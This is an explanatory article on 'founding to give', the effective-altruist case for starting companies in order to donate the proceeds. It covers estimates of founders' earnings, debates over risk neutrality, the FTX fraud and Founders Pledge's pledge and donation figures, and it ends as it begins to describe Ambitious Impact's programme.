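# Founding to give: starting companies in order to donate the proceeds

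## The argument for donors to start companies, 2012 to 2015

Founding to give means starting a high-growth company to donate the proceeds. The idea comes from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. Some people in the movement call it entrepreneurship to give. It is similar to earning to give but riskier. Earning to give means choosing a better-paid job to donate much of the extra income.

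Most people who earn to give do it on a salary. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which made the phrase well known, describes the usual pattern in *Earning to give*. A person takes a job that does no harm and gives 20 to 50 per cent of the pay to effective organisations that are short of funds. The main example is Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer at Google who could donate $125,000 a year out of a $250,000 salary. Kaufman and his wife, Julia Wise, gave about $2 million over 13 years. A founder, by contrast, has little to give for years, and then has either nothing or, occasionally, far more than a salaried engineer could donate in a lifetime.

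Someone founds to give if they start a company because they want to donate the proceeds. Many more founders start companies for the ordinary reasons and later promise some of the money to charity. Founders Pledge, a charity launched in 2015, collects these promises. These founders' donations do just as much good, but are poor evidence on whether a would-be donor should quit a job to start a company, since the founders would have started one anyway.

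### How founders make money

A startup usually needs more cash than its founders have, and many of the most ambitious ones raise it from venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies. *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship* (Hall and Woodward 2008) describes the standard deal. The founders draw a salary below what they could earn elsewhere, and their main reward is equity, or part ownership of the company. They start with most of the equity, and their fraction shrinks each time the company sells new shares to investors.

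Equity turns into money at the exit. The company may list on the stock market, after which the founders can sell their shares, or another company may buy it. If it shuts down, the equity is worthless. A sale at a low price can also leave the founders with nothing, because venture funds generally hold preferred shares, which entitle them to a fixed sum before founders and employees receive anything.

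Investors insist on these terms because they cannot observe how hard a founder works, so they tie the founder's pay to the company's success. A low salary also puts off applicants who doubt their own product. The founder bears most of the risk, having only one company, while a venture fund spreads its money over many. Hall and Woodward assembled records of 20,961 American companies, nearly all those that took venture capital between 1987 and 2008, and found that the founders' equity paid nothing in almost three-quarters of the outcomes.

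### Shulman's argument

In *Salary or startup?*, a 2012 blog post for 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman, then a researcher for the organization, used these facts to argue for founding to give. His example is a Google engineer who earns $120,000, donates some of it, and is considering whether to leave and start a company.

The argument begins with how unequal founders' payoffs are. Shulman took the figures from a 2007 working paper by Hall and Woodward, which gave the value, in 2006 dollars, of the founding team's shares at exit.

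| Team's exit value | Share of companies (%) | Share of all founders' exit value (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1 million | 67.4 | 0.7 |
| $1–10 million | 19.7 | 7.7 |
| $10–50 million | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| $50–100 million | 2.4 | 18.4 |
| $100–200 million | 1.3 | 19.0 |
| $200–500 million | 0.5 | 15.9 |
| $500 million–1 billion | 0.1 | 9.1 |
| Over $1 billion | 0.03 | 6.9 |

Two-thirds of the founding teams made less than $1 million per team. The mean was still $9.2 million, because the 2 per cent of companies that paid their founders over $100 million accounted for about half of all the money. The median company took 49 months from its first venture funding to its exit, so the average team made about $2.25 million a year.

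That sum was for a whole team, and the 2007 paper had no data on how many founders shared it. In November 2015, after the essayist Brian Tomasik queried a citation, 80,000 Hours added a correction to the post saying that a later version of the research put the average at $5.8 million per founder, or roughly $1.4 million a year. The published paper, Hall and Woodward (2010), calls the $5.8 million "exit cash". Tomasik concluded from its tables that the figure is net of the salary a founder could have earned elsewhere. Adding that salary back and subtracting the startup salary gave about $6 million of equity. Either figure is well below the one that readers had been quoting for three years.

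The next step is to work out what such a gamble is worth to somebody who means to spend the money. The first million dollars is worth more to that person than the tenth million. Economists use a coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, to describe how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as a person consumes more. For a person who consumes an amount c, that value is proportional to 1/c^γ. When γ is 0, the person is risk-neutral and cares only about the average result. When γ is 1, doubling consumption halves the value of the next dollar. Doubling consumption cuts that value to a quarter when γ is 2, and to an eighth when γ is 3.

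The coefficient can be used to calculate a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount a person would accept in place of a gamble. For example, a person with $100,000 might have a one-in-ten chance of winning $10 million, which is worth $1 million on average. With a coefficient of 1, they would trade that chance for about $59,000, and with a coefficient of 2, for about $11,000. At a coefficient of 2, a larger prize would hardly raise that amount, because the person would still have a nine-in-ten chance of winning nothing.

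Hall and Woodward made the corresponding calculation for real founding teams. The $9.2 million falls to $2.0 million at a risk-aversion coefficient of 1, to $0.9 million at 2 and to $0.6 million at 3. Shulman thought standard estimates of risk aversion implied a cut of over 90 per cent. The 2010 paper also subtracts the safe salary that the founder gives up, which makes the chance to found a venture-backed company worth only slightly more than nothing at a coefficient of 2. An engineer at Google who cares about personal comfort therefore has little reason to leave and start a company.

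Donations are different because a tenth vaccine protects a child about as well as the first did, whereas a tenth pair of shoes does its owner little good. A donor can therefore treat a guaranteed gift of $1,000 as no better than a one-in-ten chance of giving $10,000. The cut for risk aversion reflects how quickly one person runs out of good things to buy, so a donor buying vaccines for strangers doesn't need to apply it.

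Shulman then combined the two attitudes in a single plan. Instead of donating $10,000 from a salary, the engineer could start a company and promise, say, half of any proceeds above $10 million. The founder owes the gift only after becoming rich, and would barely miss the money. Shulman called the gain a "free lunch" because the founder's personal spending, adjusted for risk, can stay about the same while the expected donation rises enormously.

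In the table above, about 13 per cent of teams made more than $10 million. If every team followed the rule, the average donation would be roughly $3.6 million per team, though 87 per cent of teams would give nothing. The engineer who stayed at Google and gave $10,000 a year would donate about $41,000 in the 49 months that the median company took to exit.

Shulman added that the reasoning holds as long as the donations do not become huge relative to the cause, because a very large donor can use up the best opportunities and meet diminishing returns. This condition matters most for the rare exits that supply half the money.

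### Carey's estimate for Y Combinator

Hall and Woodward's data stop in 2008 and combine all kinds of venture-backed companies. Ryan Carey, writing for 80,000 Hours in May 2014, looked only at founders who had gone through Y Combinator, the best-known accelerator (a selective programme that trains and funds new companies).

By April 2014 about 634 companies had passed through it, with a combined value of over $26 billion. Many of them were too young to have grown much, so Carey concentrated on the early years. Founders from 2005 to 2009 held about $7 billion, or $48 million per team. Stopping the count at 2008 gave $3 billion, or $30 million per team. Carey split the difference at $39 million, assumed 2.2 founders to a team, and took seven years as the typical time since they had left the programme:

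$39 million ÷ 2.2 founders ÷ 7 years ≈ $2.5 million per founder per year

This is nearly twice the corrected average from Hall and Woodward, but it depends heavily on a few companies. The same division gives about $1.9 million a year with the earlier cut-off and $3.1 million with the later one, mostly because the later one includes Airbnb, which joined in 2009. Across all years, the founders of Airbnb, Dropbox and Stripe held about 78 per cent of founders' equity, though their companies made up only 0.5 per cent of the total number. Without them, roughly $2 billion of founders' equity remains, or about $3 million a team. Little of this wealth was cash. Companies that had already exited accounted for only $1.3 billion of the $26 billion, and the rest was mostly investors' valuations of private companies.

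The other founders did better than these proportions suggest, but most did not get rich. Of the 145 companies from the first five years, 55 had shut down, 38 had sold and 52 were still operating. Eighteen had reached a value of $40 million or more, and 15 others had sold for between $5 million and $40 million. Founders had to share those sums with investors, one another and the tax authorities.

Carey also calculated a lower figure from the price Y Combinator paid for its stakes. It invested $120,000 in each company at a valuation of $1.7 million, which left the team with $1.6 million of equity. That is about $700,000 per founder, or $100,000 a year over seven years. The true expected value had to be higher, since an accelerator buys at a discount in return for its training and contacts.

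Carey expected something between the two for later founders, and thought $2.5 million optimistic for three reasons. Investors might stop paying such high prices for technology companies. Rival accelerators had appeared and could draw away good applicants. Carey had also picked Y Combinator because it was famous for its successes, some of which were surely luck, and a group chosen that way tends to do less well afterwards. The final range was $100,000 to $2.5 million a year, a factor of 25. Ben West's 2022 re-run of the estimate, *Entrepreneurship ETG might be better than 80k thought*, was more optimistic.

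### Who can expect the average?

All of these figures cover only companies that had already passed the hardest stage of selection. Y Combinator accepted 2.5 per cent of applicants in the batch that Carey asked about. In 80,000 Hours' *The payoff and probability of obtaining venture capital* (June 2014), Carey found that, in the wider market, roughly 1 per cent of the companies that wanted venture capital obtained it, after months or years of trying. At those odds, the average gift under Shulman's donation rule falls from $3.6 million per team to $36,000, slightly less than the patient engineer would have given from a salary.

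Whether founding to give beats a salary thus depends heavily on the person. Tomasik thought 1 per cent far too low for the likely readers of such posts, who could get jobs at Google or Microsoft. Tomasik's *Calculator for Expected Utility of Founding a Startup*, from 2015, assumes a 30 per cent chance of funding on each attempt and a year and a half per attempt, so the first venture money takes five years on average to arrive. It then allows another four and a half years to the exit. Tomasik also reduced payoffs above $50 million by 30 per cent, reasoning that most talented people can tell they are not the next Bill Gates, and assumed that each extra dollar donated is worth less as the total grows. With these settings, founding a company came out only slightly ahead of a salaried job per hour worked, and other plausible settings reversed the order. Tomasik admitted that the 30 per cent chance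 of funding, one of the most important inputs, was a guess.

Shulman saw the problem early. The follow-up post, 80,000 Hours' *Entrepreneurship* (2012), compares starting a company to poker, where even the best player can lose on a given night, but some players reliably do better than others and a weak hand is a reason to leave the table. It cites a Canadian programme that graded inventions on their business prospects. Half of the inventions graded A reached the market, and none of the 163 graded E did, although almost half of the inventors who received an E carried on. Shulman also cited research on venture-backed founders. With other characteristics held equal, those who had already taken a company public had a 30 per cent chance of doing so again, against 18 per cent for first-timers. Some of that advantage may come from connections, as Shulman noted, and an invention that reaches the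 market may not make anybody rich. Still, it is sound advice to find out whether the average applies to you before choosing this path for its expected value.

The financial case for founding a startup does not extend to joining one as an early employee. According to 80,000 Hours' *Startup employees don't earn more* (2015), an early employee typically receives 1 to 5 per cent as much equity as a founder. Based on the founders' average of $1.4 million a year, that equity is worth $14,000 to $70,000 a year, and early employees earn at most a little more than they would at a large company.

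### What 80,000 Hours recommended

At first 80,000 Hours favoured entrepreneurship for altruists, with reservations. In 2013, its *Should more altruists consider entrepreneurship?* gave high expected earnings as one reason to start a company, along with the good a useful product does and the skills founders gain even if they fail. It conceded that the $9 million average covered only teams with venture capital, and that the comparison with careers such as finance was "still highly uncertain". The charity's careers profile *Found a tech startup*, updated in July 2014, went further: "Overall, we think more people should try this path." But the charity also warned there that the path suits few people, and that over half of the founders who got venture capital or a Y Combinator place ended up with only a modest salary of $30,000 to $100,000 a year. For American entrepreneurs at large, it cited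 much smaller gains from a study by Ross Levine and Yona Rubinstein, who found that people who went into business through their own incorporated company earned about 18 per cent more on average than they had as employees, and 6 per cent more at the median.

80,000 Hours is now less enthusiastic about founding to give. It still lists founding a technology company as one of two particularly high-earning paths, alongside quantitative trading. But it now says that people who found companies to give are not typical of earning to give, and that it is unsure how much to recommend trying to become extremely rich. It worries that great wealth tempts people to act unethically to protect it, and gives the example of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whom the same page once presented as a model.

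When 80,000 Hours urges people to start something, it now gives a different reason. *Founding new organisations* recommends the path for the direct good that a new organisation can do, whether or not it makes a profit. It discusses companies that aim only at growth in a few lines, mainly as training for a later, more useful venture. It says that a founder would learn a lot but would often be tied up for five to ten years, though the company might also bring in money. For people who want to build a business in order to donate, the page points to Founding to Give, a programme of the charity incubator Ambitious Impact.

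### Ben West's company

Ben West did what Shulman's engineer was considering. West spent eight years at Epic, a large health software company in Wisconsin, and had already donated over $100,000 while trying to live on the equivalent of the minimum wage. In 2015 West founded Health eFilings, whose software fills in the paperwork American doctors must submit to show the quality of their care. In a 2016 interview with HuffPost, West credited 80,000 Hours with helping with the decision. Few effective charities needed an engineering manager, and there were causes that needed money.

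West told the interviewer that expected income, counting the probability of a sale and the likely price, had risen about twentyfold since leaving Epic. West expected to donate millions, though nearly all of that was still a forecast. Six years later, in August 2022, Alpha II, which provides billing software for healthcare, bought Health eFilings. Corum Group's *Corum Client Health eFilings Acquired by Alpha II, backed by WestView Capital* (2022) announced the sale on behalf of the seller. Kennedy's *Health eFilings Acquired by Alpha II* reported that the parties released no financial terms, so outsiders cannot check the twentyfold estimate. West later wrote that the money for donations went straight into a donor-advised fund, an account from which the holder can give to charities at any time but cannot take money back. About a fifth of it had gone to charities by then.

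## Risk neutrality and the collapse of FTX, 2013 to 2026

A founder who hopes to give a few million dollars, as West did, can follow Shulman's advice to maximise the average donation. Shulman's one condition was that the gift stay small relative to the cause. In 2013 Brian Tomasik and the computer scientist Paul Christiano both examined that condition and concluded that even a small donor can have reason to worry about risk.

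### Donors who lose money together

Christiano argued that donors should consider risk because their fortunes rise and fall together. If they didn't, a donor could ignore risk, since one person's money is tiny beside everything the world gives to a cause, and twice the money should do twice the good. But people tend to give a steady share of their income, so charities have plenty of money when markets do well and run short when markets fall. A donor who holds the same investments as everyone else will be rich when the cause least needs help.

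Tomasik (2013) gave the example of a charity that prevents one unit of suffering per dollar up to $100 million, and 0.9 units per dollar after that. If the charity has $110 million, another dollar prevents 0.9 units, even if it comes from a small donor. If a crash cuts the charity's income to $90 million, another dollar prevents a full unit. A dollar donated after the crash therefore does about 11 per cent more good. Tomasik doubted that the effect was large in practice, and still thought altruists should be much closer to risk-neutral than most investors.

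This problem is smaller for startups. Much of a startup's risk is specific to that company, since its product may not work or a rival may get there first. That risk is bad for an ordinary founder, who cannot easily sell it because buyers wonder why the founder wants to get out. But other donors' money does not depend on it, so Christiano thought a startup that looks terrible to a normal person could be a good opportunity for an altruist.

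The same reasoning suggests that altruists should not all join one company. Tomasik imagined two altruists choosing between startups that each have a 3 per cent chance of paying an altruist $10 million. If money beyond $10 million adds little, they should join different startups, which raises the chance that at least one of them gets the money from 3 per cent to 5.9 per cent.

Tomasik also worried that very large donations achieve much less per dollar. A new charity's first grant may determine whether it exists, its first employees are often its best, and it cannot grow overnight to absorb a windfall of millions. A rich donor could instead fund hundreds of small charities but would have to find them, and Tomasik had needed years to identify a few excellent ones with budgets of about $1 million. Tomasik guessed that $1 billion would do at most 300 to 500 times as much good as $1 million. A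 risk-neutral donor would swap a sure $1 million for any chance of $1 billion better than 1 in 1,000, but on Tomasik's figures the chance would have to be at least 1 in 500, and perhaps 1 in 300.

### Bankman-Fried's case for taking more risk

Sam Bankman-Fried thought such limits were a long way off. After a physics degree at MIT, he joined the trading firm Jane Street, intending to earn to give. He later left to start Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm that profited from differences in the price of Bitcoin between Japan and other countries, and in 2019 he started the exchange FTX. By April 2022, when 80,000 Hours released an interview with him, he was worth tens of billions of dollars and planned to give almost all of it away. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said Bankman-Fried had gone into business mainly to fund charities, which would make FTX a case of founding to give.

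Bankman-Fried argued that doing good has no diminishing returns, since "more good is more good". He thought money might have diminishing returns, but only at an enormous scale, because fighting a single tropical disease can use a billion dollars a year and governments spend tens of trillions. He concluded that a donor could use at least $100 billion before running out of good things to fund, and should take large risks to make that much.

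The decision to start FTX came from a calculation of this kind. Alameda was already making money, and even Bankman-Fried, the most optimistic person there, gave an exchange only a 20 per cent chance of any success. But the big exchanges seemed to earn a few billion dollars a year, so a one-in-five chance of matching them was worth perhaps $400 million a year. Allowing for the likelihood that even a successful FTX would not be the largest reduced this to perhaps $100 million, which was still enough to go ahead.

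Bankman-Fried had given away $50 million to $100 million by the time of the interview. He estimated an under 10 per cent chance that his final total would be below $1 billion, and about an even chance that it would pass $50 billion. FTX failed seven months after the episode came out.

The economist Tyler Cowen had pushed the reasoning further in January 2022, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022). Bankman-Fried felt "very strongly" that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Cowen then proposed a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of losing everything, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried raised caveats about whether the two worlds would interact, but did not refuse. Cowen objected that repeated play leads to nonexistence.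 Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

Both were right, as a few rounds of the game show.

| Rounds played | Chance that anything is left | Earths if every round is won | Average number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |

After ten rounds the average has risen by 22 per cent, but the chance that anything survives is about 1 in 840. A risk-neutral player has the same reason to continue at every round, so the average keeps growing while survival becomes nearly impossible.

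Cowen's question was about welfare, though, while a founder gambles with money, and the fifteenth billion dollars may do much less good than the first. Someone could therefore fully accept Cowen's game and still refuse to stake a foundation's endowment on a coin toss.

### A sure $1 billion or a chance of $15 billion

80,000 Hours conflated the two in the text it published with the interview. It asked readers to choose between donating $1 billion for certain and a 10 per cent chance of donating $15 billion. The gamble is worth $1.5 billion on average, so 80,000 Hours recommended it and called the approach "totally rational".

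Whether the gamble is better depends on how much money the cause already has. A common assumption is that the good done rises with the logarithm of total funding, so that every doubling of the money does the same amount of good. If other donors supply F billion dollars, the two options are worth:

Sure sum: ln((F + 1) / F)

Gamble: 0.1 × ln((F + 15) / F)

| Supplied by others | Sure $1 billion | 10% chance of $15 billion |
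|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 0.182 | 0.139 |
| $10 billion | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| $20 billion | 0.049 | 0.056 |
| $60 billion | 0.017 | 0.022 |

The gamble does more good than the sure sum only when the field is larger than about $11.5 billion. The size of the field hardly matters for ordinary founders. With $5 billion from other donors, a 10 per cent chance of $15 million does almost 50 per cent more good than a sure $1 million, which is nearly its full advantage in expected value.

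The journalist Matt Yglesias criticised the example, and after FTX failed Wiblin largely agreed. *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving* (Wiblin, 2022) describes the phrase "totally rational" as something between an oversimplification and an error. In the neglected fields Bankman-Fried cared about most, an extra $15 billion would multiply total resources by two to five. The last grants from such a fund would probably do less than half as much good per dollar as the first. Wiblin would take the sure $1 billion, but would still choose a 10 per cent chance of $15 million over a sure $1 million.

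The logarithmic formula mostly supports this. The sure billion is the better choice whenever $15 billion would multiply a field's money by more than about 2.3, which covers most of Wiblin's range. Wiblin was also cautious because of Christiano's point about donors who lose money together, and because a foundation's grantees hire staff and plan careers around its money, so losing the whole endowment would leave their work unfinished.

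Misha Yagudin replied under the post that altruists probably should take the gamble. Yagudin roughly estimated that the sure sum is better only if an extra $15 billion would make the marginal grant at least three times less effective. Yagudin doubted that it would, because Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker in effective altruism, had barely changed its standard for global health grants after a big change in its funds. Wiblin accepted that there was a plausible case for either choice.

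### Should other donors play safe?

The economist Philip Trammell made a broader case for caution in 2023. He agreed that donors should maximise the expected amount of good, but disputed that this justifies unusually risky finances. The relevant measure is γ, the coefficient of an individual's risk aversion, applied here to all spending on a cause, including spending by governments and by poor people on themselves. Estimates for individuals are typically well above 1. Trammell saw few good reasons to expect a much lower figure for charity. One was that a donor willing to switch causes can move on when the best one has enough funding.

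Trammell agreed that small donors should be unusually willing to start companies. But startups, especially technology startups, tend to lose more value than the stock market in a downturn. A movement that relies on founders therefore takes on a lot of market risk, and Trammell advised its other donors to offset this by investing especially cautiously. FTX failed in 2022, the same year that cryptocurrencies crashed and Meta and Asana lost most of their value. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, had co-founded both Meta and Asana.

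A member of Open Philanthropy's staff disagreed about γ. The organisation had estimated γ at about 0.38 for the charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, so 10 per cent more spending lowers the value of the next dollar by about 3.8 per cent. At that figure, the 10 per cent chance of $15 billion is worth about 14 per cent more than the certain $1 billion, even in a field that receives only $5 billion from others. The staff member also pointed out that poor people in Africa live largely on subsistence farming, which does not follow share prices from year to year.

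Trammell had already objected in the original post that 0.38 describes what happens when one donor spends more and everybody else's spending stays the same. In a crash, many sources of money shrink together, and the value of a dollar changes faster. The critic thought it very unlikely that correcting for this would raise the figure above 1. In reply, Trammell conceded that the variety of causes could by itself reverse the conclusion, but thought effective altruism's money was unusually exposed to the market.

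This matters little to an engineer who might make $10 million from a startup, but a great deal to a founder with billions and to a movement that depends on one or two such founders.

### The fraud

FTX collapsed in November 2022. At sentencing, the trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, said that customers had lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion (Neumeister 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). Bankman-Fried had assured customers that their money was safe while spending it on property, political donations and investments, and had falsified records to hide the transfers. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024. Kaplan gave him no credit for the chance that some customers and investors would recover some of their money.

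No challenge to Bankman-Fried's conviction has succeeded so far. Kaplan denied him a new trial in April 2026, and on 12 June a federal appeals court upheld the verdict and the sentence. He applied for a presidential pardon the same week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). In September he appealed to the Supreme Court, according to Slashdot's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Former Crypto Billionaire, Appeals His Conviction To the US Supreme Court* (2026).

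### Did the reasoning contribute?

People understandably connect the fraud with risk neutrality. Someone willing to keep betting the Earth at 51 per cent odds will not find it strange to bet a company. If the next ten billion dollars are worth as much as the last ten billion, and the worst result is going back to zero, caution looks like a mistake and idle customer deposits look like a chance to make a larger bet.

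The usual reply is that fraud violates limits that advocates of high earnings had already set. 80,000 Hours tells people who earn to give to avoid harmful jobs, and in 2018 it published a guide to how people trying to do good can make things worse. Wiblin wrote that, if the news reports were right, FTX's conduct was immoral and perhaps criminal, not just a bet that lost.

The gamble also fails by the utilitarian reasoning used to justify it. A utilitarian has to count customers' losses too, so a founder who loses customers' deposits does far worse than the losing donor in the thought experiment, who only ends up with nothing. FTX's creditors and investors lost $11 billion, at least 110 times what Bankman-Fried said had gone to charity by early 2022.

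This does more to defend the principle than to defend the people who taught it. The warnings existed, but listeners to the 2022 interview did not hear them. Wiblin regretted not asking about the danger of doing harm, and admitted he had thought of that danger and the pursuit of large gains as more separate than they are. A commenter on the post asked what else 80,000 Hours had simplified in ways it did not believe. Wiblin replied that colleagues rarely checked the text published with podcast episodes, whereas the charity's articles went through substantial review.

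Bankman-Fried's motives are harder to establish. Political donations and investments could have been part of a plan to do good, but spending on property fits such a plan less well. The philosophy may have made huge risks feel normal without supplying the motive for theft. One weakness of it is that a founder who trusts their own estimates can conclude that the bet will pay off and customers will get everything back, so nobody will be harmed. A flat rule against using other people's money applies whether or not those estimates are right.

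### The cost to the movement

In an April 2022 interview, Wiblin introduced Bankman-Fried as the largest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects. Longtermist projects aim to improve the far future. Bankman-Fried's foundation aimed to give more than $100 million that year and hoped to reach billions a year within a decade. Yagudin roughly estimated that the money available to effective altruism fell from about $60 billion at the time of the interview to about $20 billion in late November. Falling technology shares account for part of that drop.

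On 17 November, 80,000 Hours put a notice above the transcript saying that it no longer endorsed Bankman-Fried as a positive example. The distrust of extreme wealth in its current careers advice came later.

People deciding whether to found a company can weigh the direct losses from fraud against the expected donations. In the venture capital data that Shulman used, about 0.03 per cent of founding teams made over $1 billion. If every one of those teams lost $11 billion of other people's money, the expected loss would be $3.3 million per founding team, almost as much as the average gift of $3.6 million under Shulman's rule. If one in ten did, the expected loss would be $330,000, or 9 per cent of the gift. Smaller frauds by less successful founders would add to the total, as would the harm to charities that had planned around the money and to the reputation of everyone else who founds companies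 to give.

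## Recruiting founders and securing their pledges, 2015 to 2026

Founders Pledge asks people who are already building companies to promise to donate part of the proceeds. Nobody has to leave a job to take part, and the charity loses little when a company fails. Its co-founder David Goldberg had earlier run a grant scheme for social entrepreneurs and concluded that start-up money helped them less than he had hoped. He then turned to ordinary technology companies and set out to make giving easy for founders who succeeded, as he explained in 80,000 Hours' *One of the most exciting new effective altruist organisations* (2015).

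### What founders promise

The first members promised at least 2 per cent of their personal proceeds from selling their company. The minimum is now 5 per cent of future proceeds, and the average pledge is over 10 per cent, according to Founders Pledge's *FAQ*. Hoble writes in *The top five reasons why founders hesitate to pledge* that many members sign when their company is raising its first outside money, and that signing takes two minutes. Investors can also join, and people who are already rich can pledge a fixed sum.

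A founder owes nothing until they make money from their shares. If the company fails or never exits, the pledge is void. Founders can also choose a rising scale, such as 10 per cent up to a certain amount and 50 per cent above it, which resembles Shulman's rule of giving half of everything over $10 million. Because the pledge covers only the founder's own proceeds, the board and investors don't have to agree to it. The founder chooses the charities, which may include their own foundation. Founders Pledge recommends charities that its researchers think are especially effective, but members can ignore the advice. Gifts to political parties and candidates do not count towards the pledge.

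It is unclear how binding the pledge is. 80,000 Hours called the pledges "legally binding" when it introduced Goldberg's interview in 2015, and a later job advertisement from Founders Pledge used the same phrase when the total had passed $3 billion. The current FAQ calls the pledge "a personal commitment" and does not mention legal force. Even an enforceable pledge would guarantee only the amount donated, since the founder can give the money to any nonprofit.

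### From pledges to donations

By November 2015, eight months after the launch, 230 founders and investors had pledged $64 million. Five had exited, and about $1.3 million was on its way to charities. The next year, Sam Altman, then president of Y Combinator, began recommending Founders Pledge to the startup founders in its program in *YC and Founders Pledge* (Altman 2016). Founders Pledge now has more than 2,300 members. The table combines figures from its *Support our mission* and *Funding high-impact global change*, the latter of which reports data up to March 2026.

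| | Total so far | In 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged | $13.6 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Donated, including to donor-advised funds | $1.7–1.9 billion | $359 million |
| Granted to charities | – | $297 million |
| Granted to recommended charities | $493 million | $193 million |

The two pages differ on total donations, probably because Founders Pledge updated them at different times. A third page, Founders Pledge's *5 Moments of Progress We're Proud Of*, puts donations above $2 billion. On the lower figures, members have donated about one dollar for every seven or eight pledged. Most startups take years to exit, so members can be keeping their pledges without having donated yet. But some of the companies will fail, so some of the $13.6 billion will never exist.

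Recommended charities have received about $493 million, most of it after 2022. The total includes some gifts from the general public. By the end of 2022 these charities had received $66 million, or 23 per cent of all grants to charities, according to Founders Pledge's *2022 FP Impact Report*. In 2025 their share was 65 per cent.

Founders Pledge may therefore have changed where founders give more than whether they give. Only five of its members in 2015 had heard of effective altruism or its charities before they joined. Goldberg expected at least a third of the pledged money to go to these charities, and thought less than a tenth would have gone to them otherwise. Founders Pledge says it moved $31.10 to charity for every dollar it spent on its own work in 2025. That figure is its members' donations divided by its running costs of $11.6 million, so it includes money the members would have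 given anyway.

### West's estimate for Y Combinator

In December 2022, a month after FTX failed, Ben West returned to the question of how much an altruist could make by starting a company, and repeated Carey's estimate for Y Combinator with newer valuations. Carey had put the average at no more than $2.5 million per founder per year. West started from the total value of the companies on Y Combinator's list of its most valuable ones, and divided it among all the companies that Y Combinator had backed:

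$561.5 billion ÷ 3,951 companies ≈ $142 million per company

$142 million × 35% held by founders ≈ $50 million per team

$50 million ÷ 2.3 founders ≈ $22 million per founder

$22 million ÷ 4.6 years ≈ $4.7 million per founder per year

This version uses the average age of all the companies. When West calculated each company's value per year separately, the results ranged from $3.8 million to $9.9 million. The lowest figure includes every company. The higher ones exclude companies that joined after 2019, which had little time to reach the list, or give more weight to older companies.

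West's figure is higher than Carey's mostly because West divided by fewer years. Carey's founders had about $18 million each, only a fifth less than West's, but Carey divided by seven years, which would lower West's figure to $3.1 million. West did not know whether companies were growing faster or the difference was a quirk of the data.

A founder also waits years for the money, while a salaried donor can give or invest some every year. West therefore discounted each stake by a fixed percentage for every year the company had existed. At 12 per cent, roughly the average yearly return on American shares, a stake worth $100 million after ten years counts as $28 million. At 20 per cent, a figure West had heard for the returns on building the effective altruism movement, the same stake counts as $11 million.

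| Yearly discount | All companies | Without those that joined after 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.8 million | $8.2 million |
| 12% | $2.0 million | $4.3 million |
| 20% | $1.3 million | $2.9 million |

One reader thought even a 20 per cent discount was too low. The reader argued that a startup should be compared with a salary invested in shares, using enough borrowed money to make the investment equally risky, which would mean a discount of 40 to 50 per cent. West saw no reason why the return on a founder's work should match the return on invested money. The reader acknowledged that the objection is weaker for altruists, because much of a startup's risk is unrelated to other donors' fortunes.

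West concluded that the figures were close to average pay in quantitative finance, so income alone gave little reason to prefer either path.

### Paper wealth

Most of this money was in company shares rather than cash. West valued listed companies at their share price in late 2022, after technology shares had fallen, but valued private companies at the price investors had last paid. Many private companies had last raised money in 2021 or early 2022, when investors were paying far more, so the estimate still used those higher prices. Readers also warned that the period from 2014 had been unusually good for startups.

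West replied that the two most valuable Y Combinator companies, Airbnb and Stripe, dated from 2008 and 2009, so a good company can outlast a bad market. That reasonably answers the worry about starting a company in a slump, but it doesn't address the problem of outdated prices.

The founders' 35 per cent share may also be too high, because the most successful companies often sell the most new shares, which leaves their founders owning a smaller fraction. But West also counted every company not on the list as worthless. Correcting that would add at most about 20 per cent to the total, and West guessed it would add 5 per cent.

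### Applicants whom Y Combinator rejects

The larger problem is that Y Combinator accepts only about 2 per cent of applicants. West objected that rejected applicants can still earn money, so multiplying $3.8 million by 2 per cent, which gives $76,000 a year, understates what an applicant can expect. Y Combinator had rejected West, who still made roughly the average in the estimate.

An applicant's expected earnings are

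0.02 × (average if accepted) + 0.98 × (average if rejected)

The estimate is about $262,000 a year if rejected founders make 5 per cent as much as accepted ones, and about $448,000 if they make 10 per cent as much. It depends almost entirely on the second term, and nobody in the discussion had evidence about that apart from West's own case. The reader who had raised the problem also thought rejected founders earned something, but much less than accepted ones.

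Nearly all the value in West's data belongs to the top 8 per cent of companies, and the top five companies hold a quarter of it. A founder who barely gets into Y Combinator should expect less than the average, because a handful of founders who were probably exceptional from the start pull the average up.

West relayed a sensible way to limit the risk, which was to spend six to twelve months on a company, apply to a leading accelerator, and close the company if it was rejected. An engineer who could donate $125,000 a year, as Jeff Kaufman could, would forgo that donation by spending a year on such an attempt. With a 2 per cent chance of the average $22 million stake, the attempt is worth about $435,000. An engineer who planned to give away half would therefore donate about $218,000 on average, before tax. Discounting at 12 per cent reduces this to about $114,000, slightly less than the $125,000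 forgone. An engineer with better odds than the typical applicant would again expect to donate more by making the attempt.

### The Founding to Give programme

After FTX failed, some effective altruists wanted more founders in the movement so that it would not depend on so few donors. Ambitious Impact (AIM) tried to supply them. Under its earlier name, Charity Entrepreneurship, it had helped launch over 30 nonprofits by selecting promising strangers, matching them with co-founders and giving them ideas to test. In 2024 it announced that it would do the same for companies.

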